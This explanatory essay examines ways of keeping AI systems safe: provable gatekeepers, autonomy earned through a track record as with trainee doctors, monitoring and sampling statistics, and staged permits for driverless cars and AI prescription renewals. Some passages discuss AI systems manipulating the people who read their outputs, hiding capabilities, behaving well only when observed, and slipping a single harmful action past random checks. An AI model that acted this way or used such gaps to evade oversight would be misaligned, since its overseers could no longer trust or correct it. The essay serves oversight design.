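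Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring a system while it runs but says monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on conditions is more useful if something checks whether they still hold. But the monitor can only react to an error that shows up in its readings early enough for the backup to act. For example, a battery that has always been less reliable than the model assumes may show no sign of it until a line fails.

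### How to delegate without delegating everything

A gatekeeper also needs a formal statement of what counts as harm, because it can check actions only against its specification. Interviewed in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who tells an employee to "go figure it out" doesn't add that the employee mustn't murder anybody or spend all the company's money on a small problem, because the employee already knows this.

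The grid specification above counts only blackouts within half an hour. An AI system could save gas by charging and discharging the battery so hard that it wears out in months, and still have a valid certificate for every step. The company could add a rule about wear, but only if it anticipated the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a measure which matches people's idea of harm in normal conditions may stop matching it when a capable system optimises against it. A more capable system may therefore need a more accurate specification.

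Ammann replies that nobody has to specify everything people value. For each use, people only need to specify which states the system must never enter. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a rule for a whole system can be easier to write than rules for its parts. Engineers can state formally that a car must not hit anyone, even if they can't define what it means for the car's software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI systems to find cases in which two draft specifications disagree, so that people can decide which draft matches what they meant.

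These replies work best when the permitted actions are few. Greene's employee can travel, sign contracts and spend money, so the employer relies on many unspoken assumptions. If a controller can only adjust power stations and batteries, its designers have far fewer assumptions to write down. For a general assistant, Greene's question still has no good answer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed model of the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

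### Whether narrow uses are enough

Ammann agrees that the method suits only some kinds of work. Power grids and supply chains are good candidates, but chatbots are not. Scientists must understand the domain well, and small differences at the start must not lead to wildly different results. The method also suits problems that involve large groups better than those that depend on particular people. For example, a town's electricity demand is fairly predictable even though nobody can predict exactly when one resident will use power.

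Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape, is frustrated that advocates call the method feasible because it applies to well-understood, closed domains, but important because of the risks from advanced AI in general. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter considers this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and researchers had not promised major projects so soon.

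Ammann gives two reasons why narrow uses could still matter a great deal. The same tools could produce separate gatekeepers for many industries. Proofs could also make power grids, water supplies and software harder to attack, which would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do.

The second reason is persuasive, but it supports protecting infrastructure rather than limiting what AI systems do. A grid that resists attack is safer whatever AI systems exist, but it doesn't stop an AI system from doing harm elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software for this reason but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He also expects that systems restricted to provable tasks could not compete with generally capable ones. A company that wants one assistant for letters, contracts and code would have to give up most of those uses to get a proof for the rest.

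### A system more capable than its designers

Researchers have long discussed "boxing" a powerful AI system by restricting how it can communicate with the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues say their proposal differs because the gatekeeper checks the content of each output, not only the channel. The gatekeeper still needs some kind of box, because it has to cover every route from the system to the outside world.

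In Conn's article, the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people could trust decisions by a system vastly smarter than they are, since traditional ways of verifying it seem to fail. Requiring proofs partly answers this doubt, because a simple program can check a proof that no human could have found. But the check can't detect whether the world model leaves out something that only the AI system has worked out.

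Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. The proofs about the software were correct, but they assumed that the chips behaved as designed. One proposed remedy is to build upwards from simple sensors, memory and processors, each with its own proof and a way of revealing tampering. Dickson doubts that users could ever confirm, without taking a machine apart, that it is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests linking proofs to machines cryptographically, but concedes that this also requires hardware that nobody has tampered with.

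The people who read an AI system's permitted messages are another weak point, because a system that understands human psychology could use those messages to influence them. One commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of the human mind. Another suggests limiting the number of bits that people receive, but nobody knows what number would be safe.

Ammann intends gatekeepers for systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new laws of physics by computation alone, and does not claim that they would hold against more capable systems. If a system could make such discoveries, even a world model based on the best available physics could leave out the system's most important options. It is unclear how anyone would know that a system had this ability, particularly if it had a reason to hide what it could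 do.

### What became of the British programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, has run the programme since mid-2024 and plans to end it in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59m. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, divided the work into three technical areas. The first would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would train AI systems to use these tools and to control complex machinery in ways that others could verify. The third would apply the results in industry.

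Dalrymple wanted at least one demonstration in which an AI system with a safety guarantee did better than existing methods, perhaps on a power grid. He hoped this would help persuade rival countries to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. In his simplified model of their incentives, it was rational for them to agree if the work took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

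ARIA changed course in November 2025 because new AI models had repeatedly exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, as he explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA had planned to give £18m to one non-profit for the training work, but he now expected many of the necessary skills to appear without it. He thought ARIA would probably select none of the applicants, so it stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. It later moved the money to the tools and cancelled that technical area.

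In the plan of May 2026, Ammann, who had become programme director, adds a political reason. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American military programme had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But writing the proofs took so much labour that few others followed, and Ammann hopes AI systems can now do most of it. ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each product. Power grids remain a possible later use.

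ARIA changed its plans because of forecasts about AI progress and international politics, not because it had tested a gatekeeper on a grid and seen it fail. Either forecast could be right whether or not gatekeepers work, so the change is not evidence for or against gatekeepers. It does make a direct test less likely before the programme ends, because the cancelled area was supposed to train the controllers. Such a test would have to measure how many safe proposals received a proof in time, how often the backup took over, how often events fell outside the world model, and whether the grid ran better than it does under existing controllers.

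The new work tests part of the proposal. Dickson expected AI systems to help find proofs, but not to help build world models until it was too late to matter. Since then, they have become much better at mathematics and programming. Ammann's plan cites a test in which one model rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. This supports the forecast about proofs, which Dickson's opponents share. It provides little evidence on the disputed forecast about world models, because a town's electricity demand can't be derived from code as a program's behaviour can.

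ARIA's attackers could still provide some evidence on the disputed part. Each team must state the threats and assumptions that its proof covers. If an attacker breaks into a system whose proof is correct, at least one of those assumptions was wrong or incomplete, which is how Dickson expects gatekeepers to fail.

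## Trainee doctors and the argument for earned autonomy

Nobody can prove in advance that a surgeon will operate safely, so hospitals rely on the surgeon's record. A trainee starts under close supervision and gets more independence as senior doctors see good work. Some companies want to treat AI agents the same way, so it matters how the medical system works and how far its judgments can be trusted.

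### How medicine grants independence

Medical schools have often assessed trainees on broad abilities such as communication and medical knowledge. *Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate, 2016) reports that supervisors found this difficult, and that the marks often didn't show whether a trainee could work alone. In 2005 ten Cate, a Dutch professor of medical education, proposed judging trainees on specific pieces of work instead. *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities* (ten Cate, 2013) explains that teachers decide how much supervision the trainee needs for each piece.

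*The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (Ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) defines such an activity, or EPA, as a unit of professional practice, such as "managing patients with cataract", that supervisors can fully entrust to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. An EPA has to be a real contribution to care, which in practice means that nobody has to check the work again. A student nurse who takes a patient's temperature and records it without a second check is performing a very small EPA, whereas a student who drafts a diagnosis that a doctor always reviews is only practising.

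Supervision has five levels:

| Level | What the trainee may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Watch |
| 2 | Do the task with a supervisor in the room |
| 3 | Do the task with a supervisor quickly available |
| 4 | Do the task unsupervised |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees |

A trainee can be at different levels for different tasks. In Taiwan, ear, nose and throat specialists expect a trainee to reach level 5 for breathing emergencies by the final year, but only level 4 for facial plastic surgery.

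Some decisions about supervision apply to a single patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a supervisor who might let a medical student interview a 29-year-old woman with a cough alone, but stay in the room for a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain. Other decisions are closer to a licence and let the trainee do a task from then on. These need evidence from several sources, such as direct observation, tests and colleagues' opinions. For most small tasks, students at Utrecht's medical school need two recent satisfactory observations and two satisfactory discussions before they can work without a supervisor in the room. In the discussions, a supervisor asks about risks and unusual cases, and might ask what the student would do when they don't know what to do.

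Ten Cate lists four conditions for trusting a trainee: ability, integrity, reliability and humility. A committee weighs the evidence, and ten Cate and Taylor warn against replacing its judgment with a count of completed assessments. They also want each EPA to list what could go wrong for patients, because assessors who lack firm grounds to fail a struggling trainee tend to promote the trainee by default.

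Independence has limits even after a trainee has earned it. A doctor trusted with complicated births at a general hospital may need supervision again at a hospital that takes only the most difficult cases. Ten Cate and Taylor also recommend an expiry date on the permission for each task, since skills fade without practice.

### How reliable the judgments are

Under the usual rule, trainees could perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, independently after 140 supervised procedures. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study in which it took 500 procedures before every trainee reached a 90 per cent success rate. A fixed number can therefore be far too low for the slowest learners.

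Supervisors' ratings depend on more than differences between trainees. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat trainees in Taiwan. Differences between trainees accounted for 26.9 per cent of the variation in ratings. Differences in how strict supervisors were accounted for 10.8 per cent, and particular supervisors rating particular trainees higher or lower accounted for 10.4 per cent. The largest part, 40.1 per cent, was unexplained variation from one occasion to the next.

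Averaging many ratings reduces the error. The table gives Chen and colleagues' projections, except for the first row, which follows from their variance figures. Dependability is the share of variation in the average ratings that comes from differences between trainees.

| Ratings | Supervisors | Kinds of task | Dependability | Standard error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
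| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 87 | 9 | 11 | 0.87 | 0.21 |

A single rating is typically wrong by almost a whole level, which is the difference between having a supervisor nearby and having none. The variety of ratings matters as well as their number. By the same formula, 20 ratings from one supervisor would have a dependability of only about 0.5, lower than that of 10 ratings from three supervisors. About 96 per cent of the trainees had at least 20 ratings, but only 71 per cent had the 30 ratings and the variety described in the fourth row.

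Results elsewhere differ widely. In a Chinese paediatric programme, *Exploration of validity evidence for core residency entrustable professional activities* attributes nearly 78.5 per cent of the variation to differences between trainees. Marks for different tasks were strongly correlated, so some supervisors may have given a trainee similar marks for everything. For medical students on hospital placements, *Implementation of core entrustable professional activities in the internal medicine clerkship* reports that adequate reliability required at least five assessments by five raters. But *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?*, a study of several institutions by Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues, found that differences between students often accounted for little of the variation, according to Chen and colleagues. Ryan and colleagues advised against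 relying on such ratings alone for important decisions.

Even consistent ratings may be wrong. *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers* reports that supervisors placed more trust in more experienced staff. The ratings may track skill, but the researchers point out that knowing someone's experience may also bias the rater. The Taiwanese figures have a similar weakness, since some of the variation between trainees reflects their years of training. Supervisors' ratings can also differ from trainees' ratings of themselves. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, the two matched on only 32 per cent of occasions, and the trainees usually rated themselves lower.

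To measure accuracy, researchers would need to know which trainees were truly ready, and *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports no known gold standard for deciding that. Chen and colleagues did not compare ratings with how trainees later treated patients, so their study supports collecting many varied ratings but can't identify a safe point for promotion.

The case for judging each task separately is stronger, because a single certificate of readiness would hide differences between tasks. According to *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, 98 per cent of graduating paediatric trainees had reached the level for unsupervised newborn care, but only 53 per cent had reached it for behavioural and mental health.

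### The same argument for AI

Applied to an AI system, the argument has four premises:

1. When an organisation starts using a system for a task, it doesn't know how reliable the system will be.
2. If the permitted actions are limited, mistakes do limited damage while evidence accumulates.
3. A good record is evidence of reliability and justifies more freedom.
4. If the system later does badly, the organisation can withdraw that freedom.

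The organisation should therefore start with few permitted actions and add more as the record improves. This is earned autonomy.

GitLab, which sells software-development tools, gives its customers advice of this kind. An agent first suggests actions, then acts with a person's approval, and finally works alone within set limits while people handle exceptions. Before each step up, the customer should set a threshold, such as a success rate over a certain number of tasks. Once the agent has passed it, GitLab says, the customer should regularly ask why the agent's autonomy hasn't widened. GitLab gives the example of a company whose first AI code reviewer was wrong so often that engineers stopped trusting it. The company then tried other reviewers with a few teams and expanded their use after they caught problems that people had missed. GitLab gives no error rates, and vendors have a commercial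 interest in customers handing more work to agents.

The idea also appears outside vendors' material. Conn wrote in 2017 that people hesitate to give a machine much control until it has proved trustworthy, as they would with a child. Some legal schemes for driverless cars also grant permission in stages.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Whether the second holds depends on the harness. A gate that checks written rules before each tool call can limit the harm from a mistake, provided that the agent can't cause the same harm another way. The third and fourth premises are more doubtful.

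### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each task, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The purchasing agent from the first section proposed twelve orders a week. At that rate, a clean record would take this long to build:

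| Orders without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 per cent | 2½ weeks |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 25 weeks |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | nearly 5 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4,800 years |

With one failure in 300 orders, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the office would need about 470 orders in all, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent. The same caution applies when a threshold is a simple success rate, because an agent that succeeds in 98 of 100 tasks could still have a failure rate of about 6 per cent.

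The record is also weaker evidence if somebody has selected it. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of an agent, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time. There is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one version completes 300 tasks without a failure, just by luck. A company that adjusts the agent after every failure and restarts the count has the same problem. Either company can avoid it by choosing a version first and then testing it on new tasks.

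Few decisions require a failure rate of one in a million, so the table doesn't rule out earned autonomy. An office that can accept an expected loss of 1 dollar per order could set the cap at 100 dollars after 300 clean orders, 500 dollars after 1,500, and 10,000 dollars after 30,000. In each case, the cap multiplied by 3/*n* is 1 dollar. The required evidence grows with the damage that one mistake can do, so the method works well for office supplies. It can't justify letting a system take an action if even one failure in a million attempts would be intolerable, because nobody can wait for a record that long, and the first failure would already be a disaster.

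### When the next task is different

The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. If 285 of the 300 clean orders were for paper and toner and 15 were for laptops, the agent could still get as many as 18 per cent of laptop orders wrong. Raising the cap makes the problem worse, because it allows orders that the agent could never place before. Chen and colleagues found that difficulty matters for doctors too, with ratings about a third of a level lower for unusual or advanced cases.

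The best reply is to keep a separate record for each kind of task, as medicine does with EPAs. The office could raise the cap for paper but keep sending laptop orders to a manager. This answers much of the objection but makes autonomy slower to earn, since each kind of task needs its own 300 clean cases to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Somebody also has to decide which tasks count as the same kind. Two invoices may look alike to a manager even though one contains an attacker's instructions.

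A new version of the model raises a similar difficulty. It may not make the same choices as the old one, so strictly speaking it starts with no track record. Changes to the prompt, tools or harness can matter too, since the same model can do much better in one harness than in another. A company that updates its agent every month may never use any single version long enough to learn much about it.

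A company can, however, quickly test a new version on thousands of stored tasks, which no hospital can do with a new doctor. It can also keep the old version running and put the new one under closer supervision, like a doctor who has changed hospitals. These options make it much easier to restart the record. But stored tasks cover only the situations that somebody saved, and Ray proved that recordings may not show how an agent behaves once a gate starts blocking it. The new version still needs some supervised work on current tasks.

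### A thousand copies of one agent

A thousand copies of a model may all make the same mistake, whereas doctors make different ones. Suppose a supplier changes its price list to show the price of a box instead of a single item. A few human buyers might misread it, but if the agent does, a thousand offices may place wrong orders on the same morning. An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once.

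Copies also have an advantage because they can share a record. A thousand offices placing twelve orders a week each would reach 3 million orders in less than five years, compared with 4,800 years for one office. One correction can fix every copy. The operator can also give a new freedom to a few offices first and cap the copies' total daily spending.

These replies are good, but the 3/*n* rule needs independent trials. A thousand orders from copies that read the same price list in the same week provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated orders. The shared record has to cover many suppliers, seasons and kinds of request, just as a trainee's ratings have to come from several supervisors.

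### Good behaviour under observation

A system might also behave well during an assessment and differently afterwards, even without intending to deceive anyone. Training could have rewarded careful behaviour in situations that resemble tests and taught it less about real work. Whether or not the system intends to deceive, more test results wouldn't help, because 3 million clean tests would be evidence of a low failure rate only in tests.

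One way to keep an AI system from noticing that an assessment is artificial is to take its record from real work. Another is to make tests more realistic, which seems possible to some extent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. The researchers could not determine whether some of the financial trades were real, and suspected that many apparent data thefts were security tests. An agent with access to the whole task might still notice clues that a single call doesn't contain.

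The organisation can also keep checking a random sample of actions indefinitely. If it inspects 5 per cent of them, an agent that misbehaves repeatedly has a 95 per cent chance of being caught by its 59th bad action (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). But an agent that misbehaves only once has a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice. Random checks therefore work well against small, repeated harms, but to guard against a single very harmful action, the organisation still needs a limit that stays in place however good the agent's record is.

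### Taking freedom back

Withdrawing autonomy works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the damage is reversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An organisation can keep requiring approval for such calls and let the agent do the rest alone, which preserves most of the benefit of autonomy.

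People may also lose the ability to take the work back. Ten Cate and Taylor report that directors of surgical training noticed a marked decline in trainees' skills after a research break of one to three years. Staff who hand over a task to an agent may lose their skills in the same way. For the fourth premise to remain true, staff need to keep doing some of the work themselves.

### When supervisors stop paying attention

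During the early stages, a person is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. In Conn's article, John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, argued that the "most dangerous" period is when people are told to sit back because a system works 99 per cent of the time. He referred to studies, which he didn't name, that found people stop paying attention when a system such as a self-driving car rarely has problems, and then struggle to refocus when one occurs.

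A manager's fading attention can cancel out most of an improvement in the agent. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's proposals are harmful and an attentive manager catches nine in ten of those. Then 1 per cent of all proposals are harmful and get through. Now suppose the agent improves until only 1 per cent of its proposals are harmful, but the manager catches only 13.6 per cent of those, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers rejected in Anthropic's experiment. Then about 0.86 per cent of all proposals are harmful and get through, almost as many as before.

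Inattention also distorts the agent's track record. GitLab recommends tracking how often people accept an agent's output, but also warns that a person who approves everything creates only an appearance of control. These recommendations conflict, because if a manager approves every request without reading it, the acceptance rate rises to 100 per cent and the agent passes the threshold. The office should instead base the record on checks made after each action, such as whether staff had really requested the order. It could also add a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, to check that the manager is still reading.

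### How users of a coding agent change with experience

Anthropic's study includes data on users of its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, they have to approve each action, but they can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, so they haven't necessarily given up oversight.

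This is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more corrections, and some may be changing a default setting they dislike. Users who approve each action also have less reason to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Not all interruptions are corrections. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who had bad experiences may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

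So the study describes how people hand over control but can't show that the agent had earned it. The figures also span several versions of the product, so the difficulty with updates applies here too. Anthropic uses the results to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action. Its experiment with testers supports the view that people catch little through approval prompts. But neither study measured how many harmful actions people catch when they monitor an agent instead, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions.

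The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped more often than users interrupted it. This could reduce supervisors' workload if the agent asks at the right moments, but Anthropic did not measure whether it does.

### An agent that learns when to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study how an agent and a person could learn when to involve the person. At each step, a fixed AI model proposes an action. A second component, called the agent, chooses "play" to carry it out or "ask" to defer to the person. At the same time, the person chooses "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the person oversees, the person can replace the action or shut the system down. In every other case, the proposed action goes ahead.

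In the main version, both players receive the same score. They lose points for an unsafe action and a few for each question and each act of oversight. With the numbers from one of their experiments, leaving out a small charge per step, this is the score when the proposed action is unsafe:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

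Both do best if the agent asks and the person oversees. When the proposed action is safe, they do best if the agent chooses "play" and the person chooses "trust", since any check would only lose them points.

Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the person's expected score can't fall. With a shared score this is obvious. They extend it to games in which the scores differ but have a common part, Φ:

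agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's choices

person's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's choices

If the agent gains by switching from "ask" to "play", Φ must have risen, because the agent's other term hasn't changed. The person benefits from the same rise. The proof also requires that the person's other term doesn't fall when the agent asks less often, which excludes people who benefit from being asked for some reason outside Φ.

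The result depends heavily on how closely the two scores match. If each player's score can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the person may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking, where γ determines how much future steps count. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the person could lose up to 40 points, almost as much as from an unsafe action.

A second theorem shows that if at least one pair of strategies never leads to an unsafe action, then there is a safe pair with the lowest possible oversight cost, and neither player can reduce that cost further by a safe change of their own. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will find this pair. In the table, "play" and "trust" is also stable, because asking helps only if the person oversees, and overseeing helps only if the agent asks. With these numbers, the agent is better off asking as long as the person oversees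 more than 0.2 per cent of the time, so a little oversight is enough to avoid this outcome. If the person never oversaw, the agent would learn not to ask.

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a simulated grid. They trained a model to reach a goal, then added lava at three places on its usual route. Without further training, the model would have walked through all three. A good record can therefore be a poor guide to safety after conditions change. The person in the simulation could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and replaced each unsafe move with a random safe one. At first about 15 per cent of test runs or moves were unsafe, and after 2,500 rounds of training none were. By then, the model asked and the person oversaw on about 28 per cent of steps.

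The second test used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions. In one, a user wants to give guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say which guests or for how long. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the person, on 114 of the tasks and tested them on the other 30. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4 per cent of the time and the simulated person oversaw 99.8 per cent of the time. At safe steps, the figures were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent.

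These results show that two models can learn to coordinate when the risks are clearly defined. Overman and Bayati labelled each step as risky or safe when they built the tasks, and a question followed by oversight always prevented the harm. A real supervisor might be tired, or might look at the request and still make the wrong decision. The players also learned by being penalised for unsafe actions, which harmed no one in the simulation but would be real accidents in an office.

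The person in this game can't stop an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily where forced intervention is impractical. An office could avoid that restriction by letting the agent decide when to ask about ordinary orders, while a gate sends every order above the cap to a manager whether or not the agent asks.

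## Permission in stages: driverless cars and prescription renewals

California gives driverless cars more freedom in stages. Utah is trying a similar approach with an AI system that renews prescriptions, and OpenAI restored access to one of its models in steps after a pause. The three cases differ a good deal in who judges the evidence and how much they require.

### California's three permits

A company that wants to run driverless cars commercially in California needs a series of permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the current rules, adopted on 28 April 2026. The company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for commercial use. These are the main conditions for an ordinary car designed to run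 with nobody at the wheel:

| | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing needed first | Tests under controlled conditions | 50,000 miles on public roads with a driver | 50,000 miles on public roads without a driver |
| Paying passengers | No | No | Yes, with separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission |
| Length of permit | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable | Until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up |

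California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* details the first two stages. The company must be able to pay $5 million in damages, and its test driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. Before removing the driver, the company must report the collisions, hard braking and system failures from its earlier tests and have a two-way link between each car and remote staff.

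At every stage, the company submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it.

The safety case matters because the mileage requirement is weak evidence by itself. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without an injury would show only that the car probably injures someone less than once every 17,000 miles. A person who drove 12,000 miles a year at that rate would injure somebody about every 17 months. The requirement also sets no maximum number of collisions, and in the first stage the test driver may have prevented some. Heavy trucks, which California barred until April 2026, need 500,000 miles at each stage, but even that distance without an injury would show only that the rate is probably below one injury per 167,000 miles.

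### Limits on place, speed and weather

A driverless permit covers the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, which engineers call the operational design domain. These include the area, types of road, speeds, hours and weather. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must certify that the car cannot drive itself outside this domain. It must also explain how the car detects weather it can't handle and then stops safely. The car itself therefore enforces these limits, although the DMV mostly relies on the company's word that it does.

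Suppose a company has a permit for city streets in the daytime, at up to 35 miles an hour. To drive at night, it needs the DMV's approval, an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles. It needs the same to enter a new area, use a new type of road, add a new model of car or raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles an hour. An increase from 35 to 50 miles an hour is just within that limit, even though it doubles the energy of a crash.

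Emergency officials can also temporarily restrict what the cars may do. If they declare an area off limits because of a fire, for example, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

### Cruise and the power to withdraw permission

The best-known withdrawal of permission took place under California's earlier rules. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial use and for testing without a driver, with immediate effect.

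The DMV concluded that the cars were not safe enough for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied the DMV's claim that the company had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so in effect it went back to the first stage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the other two permits.

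A staged scheme depends on honest reporting, because most of the evidence comes from the company that wants promotion. The 2026 rules still let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and company representatives sign their reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning someone is likely to be severely injured before an investigation could finish. In less urgent cases, it gives 30 days' notice.

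The DMV now has milder options too. It can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, or order the company to put test drivers back in its cars. To get a restriction or suspension lifted, the company has to satisfy the DMV that it has fixed the problem, but it does not have to drive another 50,000 miles first.

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to add their own evidence. They can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

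### Waymo's record

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a far longer record than any permit requires. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's own researchers compared its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed.

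Such crashes are rare, so the true reduction could be considerably smaller. The comparison group also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it fairly represents ordinary traffic but is an easier standard than a careful driver in a new car. And the miles span several versions of Waymo's software, so they are weaker evidence about the current version.

The record is still more than 1,100 times as long as the 50,000 miles that California requires before commercial use. A company can hardly collect that much evidence until it has permission to operate at scale. This supports granting permission in stages, but it also means the first passengers and pedestrians bear a risk that nobody can yet measure well.

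### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic is a company whose AI system answers health questions and can refer patients to a doctor. In January 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported that Utah had approved a 12-month trial in which the system renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can make such an exception only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In this case that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which agreed not to enforce certain licensing laws while Doctronic keeps to the agreed terms.

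The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains those terms. All three parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and the agreement excludes controlled substances. The list of more than 170 permitted drugs includes vitamins, statins, contraceptives and antidepressants, as well as drugs with more serious risks, such as the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

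A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The system checks that the name matches, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any time, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors.

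The system depends on the patient's answers to the clinical questions. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the system can't.

Doctors review fewer decisions as the trial proceeds:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
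| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, but only afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Doctronic is responsible for how its system operates, and a patient harmed by a renewal keeps every legal remedy against the company. Doctronic must also cover claims against the two state bodies. A doctor named as the prescriber who never dealt with the patient gets some protection from state professional discipline, but the agreement doesn't extend this protection to private lawsuits.

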